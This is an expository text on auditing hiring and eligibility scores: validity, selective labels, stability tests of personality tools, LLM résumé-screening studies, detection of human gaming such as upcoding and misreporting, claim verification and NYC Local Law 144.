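A score has discriminant validity if it does not mainly capture something other than the trait it is meant to measure. Donald Campbell, for whom Campbell's law is named, and Donald Fiske set out the idea in 1959. Coston gives the example of a depression questionnaire. Depression and anxiety often occur together, so the questionnaire could appear to work while really detecting anxiety. To check, a researcher needs to measure anxiety too. Similarly, Brackwater would need to know how fast its applicants read to rule out that its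 troubleshooting test mostly rewards fast readers.

### When only recruits have outcomes

A firm has no outcomes for the applicants it turned away, a problem known as selective labels. One consequence is range restriction. Recruits' scores vary less than applicants' scores, so the correlation between score and performance is lower among recruits than among applicants.

Suppose the correlation is 0.5 among all applicants, score and performance are jointly normal, and the firm hires the top tenth by score. The standard deviation of recruits' scores is then only 0.41 times that of applicants' scores. If R is the correlation among applicants and u is this ratio, the correlation among recruits is

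R × u ÷ √(1 − R² + R² × u²) = 0.5 × 0.41 ÷ √(0.75 + 0.25 × 0.17), or about 0.23

An auditor who saw only the 0.23 might scrap a useful score. The auditor could recover the 0.5 by running the formula backwards, but only if they knew u. Suppose managers had often hired people from further down the list, so that u was 0.7. The same 0.23 would then correspond to a correlation of 0.32 among applicants, and an auditor who assumed u was 0.41 would overstate the score's validity by more than half. Sackett and colleagues criticised this kind of overcorrection in older research.

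The formula also assumes that the firm selected people by score alone. Suppose 100 applicants have never worked in support, and managers hire only five of them, each after a phone call in which the applicant explained a fault unusually well. Four of the five do well in the job, but only 38 of the other 95 would have. The firm's records therefore show a success rate of 80% for people without experience, although the true rate for all 100 is 42%. Software trained on those records will overrate the next 100 applicants without experience. No correction for the range of scores can fix this, because the firm has no record of the phone calls.

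Some vendors work around the gap in the records by training software to predict the recruiter's decision or by counting everyone who was not interviewed as a failure. Both methods assume that the recruiter was right.

### Choosing some people the score would reject

The direct remedy is to select some applicants who would normally be rejected and see how they do. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, estimated the effect of doing this at a Fortune 500 company that received 88,666 applications between January 2016 and April 2019 for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. Its recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants on the résumé alone, and a tenth of those they interviewed were hired.

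The researchers trained two programs on the records from 2016 and 2017, then simulated their choices from January 2018 onwards. Both programs estimated the chance that an applicant would be hired if interviewed. One simply chose the applicants with the highest estimates. The other added a bonus for being unlike the people already on record:

exploration score = estimated chance of being hired + 1.96 × unfamiliarity

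Unfamiliarity measures how far an applicant's features lie from the average in the training records, and a given distance counts for more on features that vary little in those records. The bonus for a given kind of applicant shrinks as the program sees more of them. After every hundred applicants, each program learned the outcomes of the applicants it had chosen, but only for those the company had actually interviewed.

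| Who chooses the interviewees | Interviewees hired | Black or Hispanic interviewees |
|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Program that only predicts | 32% | 4.2% |
| Program that also explores | 27% | 24.3% |

Exploring therefore lowered the hiring rate by about five percentage points compared with pure prediction, but still did far better than the recruiters. The 32% and 27% are estimates, since many of the people the programs chose were never interviewed. Li and colleagues filled the gaps with the outcomes of similar applicants who were. This works only if the recruiters were not acting on useful information missing from the data, such as what Brackwater's managers learned from their phone calls.

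There are good reasons to think the recruiters were not selecting applicants for qualities the researchers couldn't see. The recruiters never spoke to applicants and saw little more information than the researchers did. The company also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters could spot such hidden qualities, the few people whom strict recruiters let through should have done better at interview, but they did not. A separate comparison, which does not rely on this assumption about recruiters, covers people who got an interview only because they drew a lenient recruiter. Of those with above-median exploration scores, 8.5% were hired, compared with 6.3% of the rest. This difference is in the same direction, but the margins of error are wide enough that it could be due to chance.

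The label is a bigger limitation. Getting and accepting an offer shows that the company's interviewers liked someone, not that the person was good at the work. Only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants in the training data had performance ratings. Among recruits with ratings, those favoured by the programs did no worse than those favoured by recruiters, and perhaps better, but the evidence is weak.

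Over 16 months of real data, neither program visibly learned anything new. To test whether exploration helps when applicants change, Li and colleagues simulated a steady rise in Black applicants' prospects during 2018, until all of them would have been hired. The exploring program detected the change much sooner, because the other program chose so few Black applicants for interviews that it had little data to learn from. When the researchers instead simulated a fall in a minority group's prospects, the exploring program chose far fewer applicants from that group.

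A random draw from the rejected applicants would give an auditor a better estimate of validity than an exploration bonus, which favours unusual people and may pass over ordinary ones with low scores. But the draw would need to be large. Suppose Brackwater filled thirty jobs by drawing lots among all its applicants, and the score correlated with their performance at 0.5. The 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.17 to 0.73, a range that includes both poor and excellent tests. If Brackwater filled one job a year this way, collecting even that sample would take thirty years. A vendor that pooled random hires from many clients with similar jobs could get a useful answer much sooner. Random interviews cost less than random jobs, but they produce only an interviewer's opinion.

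### Giving a tool the same person twice

An outsider can audit a tool without outcome data by giving it two versions of the same information and checking whether the score changes. Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022), in *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, did this with Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that estimated personality from a résumé or a LinkedIn profile. Both reported dominance, influence, steadiness and a fourth trait, which Crystal called conscientiousness and Humantic AI called calculativeness. Humantic AI also gave scores for the Big Five, a better-studied set of personality traits.

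The researchers began with the vendors' own assumptions. For example, both products let employers rank one applicant's résumé against another's LinkedIn profile, which makes sense only if the two sources give the same person similar scores. The team then collected résumés and profiles from 94 graduate students in technical subjects at New York University, prepared versions that differed, as far as possible, in only one respect, and correlated the scores for each pair of versions. Following a well-known textbook, they treated a correlation of 0.90 as the minimum for decisions about individuals and 0.95 as the desirable standard. The tests ran from November 2020 to September 2021, so the results describe the products at that time and are not a guide to what they do now.

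The table gives the lowest and highest correlation across the traits.

| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the résumé | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| LinkedIn address added to the résumé | not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| LinkedIn profile used instead of the résumé | 0.23 to 0.53 | −0.31 to 0.30 |
| Same résumé scored a month later | no change | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| LinkedIn profile scored 7 to 10 months later | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

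The Humantic AI figures comparing LinkedIn profiles with résumés come from the 27 students whose résumés did not mention LinkedIn. For the others, the product seemed to use the profile instead of the résumé. The researchers found that once it had processed a document containing both an email address and a LinkedIn address, it gave the same personality to a page that was blank except for that email address.

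Comparing only averages would have missed much of the instability. Crystal's median scores barely changed between file formats, but two students scored around 30 for steadiness when they submitted plain text and around 60 when they submitted a PDF. Two other students' scores shifted in the opposite direction.

An unstable score is limited in how well it can track a trait. If two versions of the input are equally good measures and their errors are unrelated, the score's correlation with any trait can be no higher than the square root of the correlation between the two versions' scores. Crystal's dominance scores from résumés and profiles correlated at 0.23, so the ceiling is about 0.48. The ceiling might be somewhat higher for a more varied group, because students on similar courses have a narrow range of personalities, which lowers correlations just as hiring only high scorers does. Rhea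 and colleagues chose a narrow group deliberately, since people who apply for the same job also tend to be alike. The comparison over several months is the hardest to interpret, because the students may have edited their profiles in the meantime.

A valid score must be stable, but stability doesn't show that a score is valid. A tool that rated dominance by the length of a person's surname would give that person the same score in every file format and every month. Brackwater's formula is also stable, because a line about a ticketing program earns 30 points every time.

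### Pairs with a known answer

To find out whether a tool responds to the right things, an auditor needs applicants whose relative merit is known. Real applicants seldom provide this, because each tends to have something the other lacks. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, built such applicants from 186 real job descriptions. For each one, they used language models to:

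1. list the required and the preferred qualifications;
2. write a résumé that meets every requirement and nothing more;
3. make a weaker version by removing one, two or three requirements, and a stronger version by adding one, two or three preferred qualifications;
4. make an equal version by rewording the résumé, then add a name or an award to each copy that suggests a different race or gender.

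In an unequal pair, one applicant has all the relevant qualifications of the other and at least one more, so any sensible screener should prefer that applicant. In an equal pair, it should decline to choose. The researchers checked 80 pairs by hand and removed four with small errors. They then asked nine language models to compare résumés and calculated two measures:

criterion validity = share of unequal pairs in which the model picks the better résumé

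discriminant validity = share of equal pairs in which the model declines to choose

Both terms have narrower meanings here than in psychology. No one in the test does the advertised job, so the "criterion" is the list of qualifications in the advertisement.

| Model | Better résumé picked, one qualification apart | Better résumé picked, three apart | No choice between equals (software engineers) |
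|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 99% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 96–99% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 95–99% | 75% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% |

The lower figure in each range is for résumés that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote, and the higher is for those that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote. All nine models date from 2024 and 2025, and their makers have since released much stronger ones, so the table is more useful for understanding how the measures behave than for choosing a screener.

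Accuracy on unequal pairs and accuracy on equal pairs have to be read together, because a model that always declined to choose would get 0% on the first and 100% on the second. Llama 3.3 70B leaned that way, with refusals to choose making up 94% of its errors on unequal pairs. Llama 3.1 8B picked the worse résumé in most of its errors on unequal pairs, and it nearly always chose one of two equal résumés. When models chose between equal résumés, they sometimes cited "better formatting" even though the formats were much the same.

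A refusal does less harm than a wrong choice if a person then looks at both résumés. Software that has to produce a shortlist cannot refuse. Castleman and colleagues also tested models that had to choose between equally qualified candidates, where each group should be selected about half the time. Several models selected White men least often, while GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups.

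How often the models picked the better applicant also depended on the instructions and the résumés used. When a person reworded the instructions, Gemma's success rate on unequal pairs for software engineers fell from 96% to 69%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell only from 97% to 95%. The models' success rate averaged about nine percentage points lower on real résumés, taken from an online forum and edited to create known differences, than on invented ones.

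### The form of the question

Newer models are also sensitive to how an employer asks. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) used a similar method to build 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India. They gave the résumés to four open-weight models (MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B) and asked for six kinds of judgement, including a yes or no, a score out of 100, a checklist of qualifications and a comparison between applicants.

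When the researchers removed or added three qualifications, scores out of 100 changed most reliably, while yes-or-no answers often did not change. For a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 after three required qualifications were removed from the résumé, but it still shortlisted the applicant every time. Asking the models for a checklist did not solve this. They reliably detected added preferred qualifications, but the share of missing requirements they detected ranged from 26% for MiniMax-M3 to 87% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

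Comparisons had a different fault, as their results depended on the order of the résumés. All four models picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second. When it came first, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked it less than half the time. In lists of four, the strongest applicant did best when listed last. An employer can detect this by asking just once more with the order reversed, and can then send every pair with conflicting answers to a person.

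The same score also meant different things from different models. Roy and colleagues found the cut-off that best matched each model's own yes-or-no answers: 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 73 for the other two. A firm that kept its cut-off at 60 while switching models could therefore become stricter or more lenient without meaning to.

Names, including surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Tribes, had no statistically significant effect on average scores, but individual scores could still differ widely. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same version of a surgeon's résumé 30 points under one name and 70 under another. The researchers picked out such cases after seeing the results, and the differences went in both directions, so they are better evidence of erratic scoring than of bias against a group.

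Known answers are also not fully certain. When Roy and colleagues asked 15 experts to check the jobs and the intended order of the résumés, average agreement was 81%.

Constructed pairs would miss two faults that matter at Brackwater. The job advertisement defines merit in these pairs, so if it asks for a ticketing program that makes no difference to the work, a model that favours applicants who list the program counts as valid. The résumés also contain no false claims, so a screener that accepts every claim as true could still get a perfect score. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments do not establish whether the judgements predict job performance.

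### Predicting a forbidden outcome

Coston designed a statistical test for auditors who have records of real people. The auditor names one or more permitted outcomes, such as grades, and a forbidden one, such as gender. The score passes only if there is strong evidence that it predicts the permitted outcomes better than the forbidden one. Coston calls this falsification because the auditor looks for a specific way the claim of validity could fail.

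The test first turns the score into a probability for each outcome, using a separate set of records. This step, called calibration, is necessary because a score designed to predict grades is not on the right scale for predicting gender. The auditor then measures how wrong each probability was for each person. One common measure is log loss, the negative of the natural logarithm of the probability given to what really happened. Suppose a student's score implies a 70% chance of good grades and a 55% chance of being a woman, and both turn out to be true. The losses are 0.36 for grades and 0.60 for gender, so

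difference = loss on the forbidden outcome − loss on the permitted outcome = 0.60 − 0.36 = 0.24

A positive difference means the score did better on the permitted outcome for this student. If there is one permitted outcome, the auditor tests whether the differences tend to be positive across students. If there are several, the auditor ranks the losses for each student and tests whether the forbidden outcome tends to come near the bottom.

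Coston tried this on data about US law students. The score used admission test results and earlier university grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The permitted outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam, which lawyers need to practise. Compared with these three outcomes, gender was the worst-predicted for 45.7% of students and the best-predicted for 2.4%, so the score passed. Race, recorded only as White or non-White, was the best-predicted outcome for 91%, so the score did not pass.

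The result for race is weaker evidence than it looks, because 93% of students in these data are White. After calibration, a score with no information about race would give everyone a 93% chance of being White. The loss would be only 0.07 for each White student, compared with 0.69 for a coin-toss prediction of above-median grades. Race would therefore look easy to predict for about 93% of students, whatever the score contained. Calibration does not correct for this imbalance, which may explain why a model that Coston had trained to hide race also failed, even though its predictions had a correlation of only 0.10 with race.

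A measure that does not depend on the share of White students does support the concern about the original score. A randomly chosen White student had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-White student 89% of the time. A randomly chosen student with above-median first-year grades had a higher score than one with below-median grades only 63% of the time. An auditor could combine the two approaches by measuring how far the score reduces each loss below the loss from predicting with the overall shares alone.

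Coston treats a failure to pass as inconclusive. The test limits the chance of passing a score that predicts the forbidden outcome at least as well as the intended one, usually to 5%, but it does not limit the chance of failing a good score. A score may fail because it tracks the forbidden outcome or because there are too few records to tell. Coston advises collecting more data first. If the score still fails, the developers should reconsider what they are predicting rather than adjust the model until a version passes. An auditor who tests several models or several forbidden outcomes also needs stronger evidence for each, since one might pass by luck. In Coston's other example, a widely used score for predicting re-arrest narrowly failed the test for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025.

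A flawed score can still pass, because the test compares it only with outcomes that someone thought to name and record. If Brackwater's supervisors overrate confident people and its software has learned to give those people high scores, the score could pass easily because it predicts ratings far better than it predicts gender or race. Exposing the fault would take a separate measure of confidence. The selective labels problem also applies here, because law schools have grades only for the students they admitted.

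### Old records and new applicants

Brackwater's rule could pass all of these checks. It gives a résumé the same score in any file format, and it scores an applicant who names a ticketing program higher than an otherwise identical one who does not. In the firm's old records, it might well predict ratings better than it predicts gender. Even results from recruits chosen at random would support the rule, if the firm hired them before applicants learned about the 30 points.

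The correlation between naming a program on a résumé and ability was 0.40 at first, but fell to 0.14 once most applicants had learned to add the line. The firm could detect this drop by hiring a new group of applicants at random, but only after they had worked there long enough for it to judge them. An auditor could not detect it with constructed pairs of résumés, however often they repeated the test, because the extra line in those résumés always represents a real skill.

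## Testing whether people are responding to the score

Suppose the share of Brackwater's applicants whose résumés name a ticketing program rises from 50% to 85%. Applicants may have learned that the line is worth 30 points and added it without becoming better at the job, which is gaming. They may have worked on support desks to earn the line and become better troubleshooters, which is improvement. Or a nearby call centre may have closed, and hundreds of experienced people who know nothing about the score are now applying. Brackwater should cut the weight in the first case, but may have nothing to fix in the other two. It cannot tell which case applies from old records and constructed résumés, so it needs a separate audit of how applicants behave.

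The table shows what an auditor would expect to find under each explanation.

| Evidence | Gaming | Improvement | Different applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features of people who apply both before and after learning the rule | Change | Change | Stay the same |
| The same people's marks on a supervised exercise that doesn't count | Stay the same | Rise | Stay the same |
| Facts applicants can't change, such as the year they left school | Stay the same | Stay the same | Change |

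Real applicant pools usually contain both people who have gamed the score and people who have improved. People who reapply are also unusual, because most of them failed the first time and had more reason to change something. Results from the supervised exercise are the hardest evidence to collect, but without them or data on later job performance, an auditor can't tell gaming from improvement.

### Ranking insurers by their willingness to game

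*Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg et al., 2024) presents a way to look for gaming using only existing records. Its main example is US health insurers that report their members' diagnoses to the government. A public formula turns the diagnoses into payments, so an insurer can gain by reporting illnesses that patients don't have. This practice, known as upcoding, is illegal and by one estimate costs taxpayers over $12 billion a year. Auditors can't just pick the insurers with the highest rates of diagnosis, because some insurers have sicker members.

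In the model, each insurer chooses the rate of diagnosis to report that maximises

payment(reported rate) − λ × cost(reported rate − true rate)

Here λ is the gaming deterrence parameter, which measures how strongly the cost of exaggerating deters a particular insurer. A lower λ means more gaming. In one of the paper's examples, the payment equals the reported rate and the cost is the square of the exaggeration, weighted by λ, so the most profitable exaggeration is 1/(2λ).

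| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 10 | 30 |
| True rate | 5% | 12% |
| Reported rate | 10% | 13.7% |
| Lowest λ consistent with the reported rate | 5 | 3.66 |

An auditor sees only the reported rates, so A's λ could be anywhere from 5, if all its diagnoses were false, to infinity, if they were all true and A never exaggerated. The parameter is only partly identifiable, because the data give a minimum but no maximum. Ranking insurers by the minimum here would make B look like the worse offender, although A exaggerates three times as much.

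The auditor can still recover the right order by comparing what both insurers would have reported for the same patients. For A's patients, A reports 10%, but B would have reported only 6.7%. Chang and colleagues prove that the insurer that would report the higher rate for the same patients has the lower λ. Nobody observes what B would have reported for A's patients, but a statistical model can estimate it from B's records of similar people. This is the same problem as estimating a drug's effect from patients who did and didn't take it, with the insurer in place of the drug. The method compares every pair of insurers this way and ranks the insurers by the results.

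It rests on eight assumptions:

1. All insurers face the same payment formula and the same basic cost of exaggerating, before λ scales it.
2. Payment rises with the reported rate.
3. Exaggeration costs nothing at zero and rises ever faster as it grows.
4. Payment rises in proportion to the reported rate, or more slowly.
5. The true rate depends only on the patients' recorded characteristics.
6. Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, which insurer they have is unrelated to the diagnosis any given insurer would report for them.
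7. The diagnosis on file is the one that the patient's own insurer would report.
8. Every kind of patient has some chance of being with each insurer.

The sixth is a strong assumption that nobody can verify from the data. The method also counts any remaining difference between insurers as gaming. If an insurer's doctors screened people more thoroughly, they would find more real cases of diabetes, and the insurer would rank as a worse offender.

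Chang and colleagues first tried the method on simulated data that satisfied the assumptions needed for causal inference. With 20 agents whose populations differed strongly, the best version found 86% of the five worst offenders in its first seven audits. A method that looks for unusual records found 52%, and random picks would find 35% on average. When the populations were alike, the best version did no better than the method that looks for unusual records.

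The case study on real data provides much weaker evidence. Insurers' records are hard to obtain, so the researchers used records of 37,893 people whose healthcare providers billed Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, directly. They treated each state as one agent and ranked the states by their rates of diabetes diagnosis in 2019, adjusting for patients' demographics and 2018 diagnoses. They then compared the ranking with 104 statistics about each state's health system. Four of the five strongest positive correlations involved for-profit providers, which many researchers suspect of more upcoding. But the largest correlation was only 0.29 (p = 0.036), and the other four were not statistically significant. If all 104 statistics were unrelated to the ranking, about five would still be statistically significant by chance. Adjusting for 2018 diagnoses could also hide overdiagnosis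 in 2019, because providers that overdiagnosed patients in 2018 would have made those patients look sicker.

Chang and colleagues warn that such rankings could lead to "extraneous or weaponized accusations of gaming", and that individuals are often less able than large organisations to answer an accusation. Gaming by individuals may also reflect unequal circumstances. They recommend running the method alongside existing audits at first, showing its results but not acting on them.

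The method needs many records for each agent, so Brackwater couldn't use it on individual applicants. A large employer could use it to compare recruitment agencies that each send hundreds of people. A high rank would justify checking an agency's candidates, but it wouldn't prove that the agency coached them to cheat.

### Comparing features before and after people learn the rule

An auditor who knows when people learned a rule can compare the features they showed before and after. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, did this with a Colombian poverty score that ran from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families scoring 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. The data cover about 18 million people whom local officials interviewed between 1994 and 2003. After the officials learned the formula in the late 1990s, the data began to show far fewer families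 just above 47 than at or just below it.

The researchers also looked for places where many families gave almost identical answers in the same month. Of these families, 97% scored below 47, and 91% were interviewed after 1997. The recorded scores mostly matched the formula's result for the recorded answers, so someone had usually changed the answers rather than the final score. Families may have lied, but Camacho and Conover argue that local politicians were also involved, partly because the drop was larger where mayoral elections were closer. An employer should likewise consider whether recruiters or agencies are changing applicants' features for them.

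To rule out a change in the economy as the cause, the researchers calculated the same score from separate household surveys, where families had nothing to gain by appearing poor. Those scores showed no jump at 47. The balance of interviews between richer and poorer neighbourhoods also stayed fairly constant, which suggests that a change in who applied was not the cause either.

This design takes little work if the organisation has kept dated records, but it needs a reasonably clear date when people learned the rule. The jump at 47 was easy to see because the cut-off was fixed and known. Brackwater interviews its fifty highest scorers, so its cut-off changes from year to year and applicants have no fixed number to aim for.

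Randomly varying what people learn makes the comparison much stronger. In *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020) worked with the Indonesian government on a 2015 census that helped decide which households could get aid. In randomly chosen provinces, the census included a question about whether households owned a flat-screen television. Elsewhere, it included one about how many rooms they had. In a separate national survey about six months later, households in the television provinces were 15% less likely to report owning one. A year after that, the difference had disappeared.

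Television sales did not fall. The sales data gave Banerjee and colleagues an independent check on reported ownership, so they could separate misreporting from a real change. They estimate that misreporting accounted for at least 96% of the drop in reported ownership. A real change could still have been gaming, because avoiding buying a television does not make a family poorer. An employer could randomise in the same way by telling some applicants more about the score than others, but it would have to accept giving some applicants better information, and people would probably share it.

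### Scoring people when nothing depends on it

An employer can also run a new scoring rule in the background while it chooses people by its old method. Applicants don't know about the new rule, so their features provide a baseline from before anyone had a reason to respond to it. If the features shift after the employer starts using the score, and the mix of applicants is the same, people are probably responding. The Colombian household surveys and the weeks without incentives in the Kenyan phone experiment served as baselines of this kind.

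Background scoring also lets the employer hire some people whom the new score would have rejected and later see how they perform. This is not as good as hiring at random, because the old method still determines who gets in. The main drawback is delay, during which the employer has to pay for a score it can't yet use. Once it starts using the score, the employer could permanently keep a small group on the old method to show whether later changes come from the rule or from the job market.

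The baseline is useful only if people believe that nothing depends on it. The Indonesian households seem to have hidden televisions even from a survey unconnected with aid. Tests can have the opposite problem, because people with nothing to gain may not try. If marks rise once the test counts, the cause could then be greater effort rather than gaming or improvement.

### Verifying a random sample of claims

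Misrepresentation is the easiest kind of gaming to detect directly, because an auditor can ask for proof. The University of California has asked for proof of applicants' claims about activities, jobs and awards since the early 2000s. Education Week (2002) reported that one of 437 students in pilot checks could not verify a claim. That result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.3%.

The Los Angeles Times' *Applying to UC?* (2009) reported that an administrator and three verifiers checked about 1,000 of the university's 98,000 freshman applicants each year. They asked each of these applicants to prove one claim, such as a part in a school play, with evidence such as a theatre programme or a teacher's letter. No more than 10 to 15 applicants a year failed to provide enough evidence, and staff believed that only a couple of those were lying outright. Because the university checked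 only one claim per applicant, the share of applicants who made any false claim could be higher than these figures suggest. If 1% of claims were false and each applicant made ten, up to 10% of applicants would have made at least one false claim.

People who don't reply make the results harder to interpret. The University of California's *Systemwide Audit of Undergraduate Admissions* (2020) states that the university typically cancelled nearly 100 applications a year because applicants did not respond, and fewer than six because applicants admitted falsifying something. Some of those who didn't respond may have had something to hide, while others may have missed the letter. The auditors also examined 25 of the 2,000 checks from the audit period and all 21 cases in which the university had excused someone from providing proof. They found documents that anyone could have printed at home, and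 in nearly half of the excused cases, the university could have followed up but did not. One applicant who had to verify a science competition prize sent evidence of a music course instead and was excused.

The US government checks a sample of the diagnoses reported by plans in Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of Medicare, against patients' records (Analysis Group, 2026). The money at stake can justify a much larger checking operation than a university's. Government audits of two plans found almost $180 million in overpayments over two years (Parduhn, *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*, 2026). In November 2026, the agency in charge proposed changes to its checks that it estimates could recover about $9 billion for each payment year (EconoTimes, *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal*, 2026).

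Brackwater could do this with less work. If about 10% of the applicants who name a ticketing program had never used one, a random sample of 140 would estimate the rate to within about five percentage points. At fifteen minutes a call, that would take 35 hours. Checking only suspicious applicants would catch more false claims per hour, but it wouldn't show how common they are. Neither approach would detect applicants who add a line to get the 30 points if the line is true.

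Checks can also change the behaviour they measure. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, model a loan applicant who can qualify by earning a credential, at a cost of 0.6, or by lying about assets, at a cost of 0.2. Getting the loan is worth 1 and being caught is worth −1, so a liar who is caught ends up 2 worse off than one who is not. The full cost of lying is

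0.2 + 2 × chance of being caught

With a 5% chance of being checked, lying costs the applicant 0.3, so they lie. At 40%, lying costs 1.0, so they earn the credential instead. The two options cost the same at 20%. Checking more than that deters nobody else in this example, but it exposes more honest applicants to false accusations. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that, in their model, overall welfare is highest when checks are just strong enough to deter gaming. They also find that an organisation that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations will prefer rare checks with severe penalties, while a planner who counts that harm will prefer more frequent checks with milder penalties.

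The university checked about 1% of applicants. At that rate, the model's applicant would lie unless the penalty for being caught were 40 times the value of the loan. The low failure rates suggest that most students have scruples about lying or overestimate their chance of being caught. The checks were partly meant to deter lying, and university officials told the Los Angeles Times they hoped the few cases they caught would keep everyone else honest.

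### Tracking whether the score still predicts performance

To measure how much a response has harmed selection, which none of these checks does, an employer has to compare the correlation between score and job performance in an earlier and a later period. Galdin and Silbert did this with tailored proposals on Freelancer.com, and Reyes and colleagues with Brazilian exam scores.

The difficulty is the number of people it takes. Suppose the correlation among recruits falls from 0.30 to 0.15, and the employer wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall and no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The standard method first converts each correlation, r, to a scale on which its random error hardly depends on its size:

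z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r))

This gives 0.310 and 0.151, a difference of 0.158 before rounding. With n recruits in each period, the standard error of the difference is √(2 ÷ (n − 3)). The difference has to be 2.80 times as large as its standard error, where 2.80 is 1.96 for the false alarm rate plus 0.84 for the power. Therefore

n = 3 + 2 × (2.80 ÷ 0.158)², or about 630 in each period

Brackwater hires ten people a year, so it would need 63 years of recruits on each side of the change. Even a firm with 100 recruits in each period would have only about a 20% chance of detecting that the score had lost half its correlation with performance. A small employer that finds no significant change has therefore learned very little about whether the correlation has fallen.

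The firm needs even more recruits if the correlation falls from 0.30 to 0.15 among all applicants and the firm hires the top tenth by score. The correlation among recruits then falls only from about 0.13 to 0.06, and detecting that fall takes around 3,500 recruits in each period. Testing only for a fall, and not for a change in either direction, reduces the original 630 to about 500.

A vendor can run this test much more easily because it can pool recruits from many clients. If 63 clients each hired ten people a year for similar jobs, it would have data on 630 recruits after a year. If it already had data on 5,000 from before the change, it would need only about 340 new ones. It should calculate correlations within each client before combining them, because one firm's supervisors may give higher ratings than another's. The pooled figure could also mask a serious problem at a single client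 whose rule had leaked. Small employers that buy a score could require the vendor to share these results as part of the contract, since they can't realistically produce them alone.

A score's correlation with supervisors' ratings can fall even when nobody is gaming the score, for example because new supervisors rate less consistently or the job has changed. The correlation can also hold steady while applicants waste a great deal of effort on raising their scores. An auditor therefore needs evidence about features as well as outcomes.

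### Applicants who look more alike

Performance data take months or years to arrive, so an earlier warning would be valuable. *How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates' Behavior*, a 2025 *Harvard Business Review* article about experiments by Goergen and colleagues, reprinted by the American Association for Physician Leadership, proposes a check that employers could add to their regular audits. Employers would look at whether candidates' responses are becoming more alike over time, and whether candidates are presenting themselves as more analytical while playing down other traits. The check doesn't require performance data and costs almost nothing, because the employer already has the responses.

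But applicants can become more alike while a feature becomes more informative. When half of Brackwater's applicants named a ticketing program, two drawn at random had a 50% chance of matching on this feature, and its correlation with ability was 0.40. If 480 of the 500 able applicants and 160 of the 500 others named one, the chance of a match would rise to 54% and the correlation to 0.67. If 450 able applicants and 400 others named one, the chance of a match would be 75%, but the correlation would be only 0.14. Applicants look more alike in both cases, so telling the cases apart requires information about applicants' ability.

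A feature can also lose its value without people becoming more alike. On Freelancer.com, tailoring scores varied more after ChatGPT appeared, so this check would have missed the loss. If Brackwater began advertising at a single college, its applicants would look more alike even if none of them knew about the score. A change in similarity, in either direction, is a good reason to verify a sample of claims or set a supervised exercise, but not to drop a feature or accuse anyone of gaming.

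## What hiring laws require auditors to check

Firms that test their scores for validity or gaming usually do so voluntarily. New York City's Local Law 144, the best-known audit law for hiring software, requires only a comparison of how often the software favours people from different groups. An employer can comply without evidence that the score tracks the intended trait, that the label matches the employer's aim, or that applicants haven't learned to game the rule.

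### New York City's impact ratio

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies in the city that use automated tools to "substantially assist or replace" human decisions about hiring or promotion. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool falls under the law only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement. Brackwater picks its fifty interviewees by score alone, so it would have to comply if it hired in the city.

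The employer must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year. As JD Supra's *NYC Publishes Final Rule for AEDT Law and Identifies New Enforcement Date* explains, people who helped develop, distribute or use the tool don't count as independent, and neither do people with a financial interest in it. The auditor works out what share of each group the tool selects and then calculates

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

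If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 24 ÷ 30 = 0.8. The auditor repeats this for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Black women, but may leave out any group with less than 2% of the data, according to Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023*.

According to *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023), the employer must publish a summary with the source of the data, the number of applicants, the number whose group is unknown, and all the rates and ratios. The employer must also tell candidates in advance that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. This gives applicants more to act on than being told only that an AI will assess them. But the law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and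 keep using the tool. The published figure might still help someone suing under another law.

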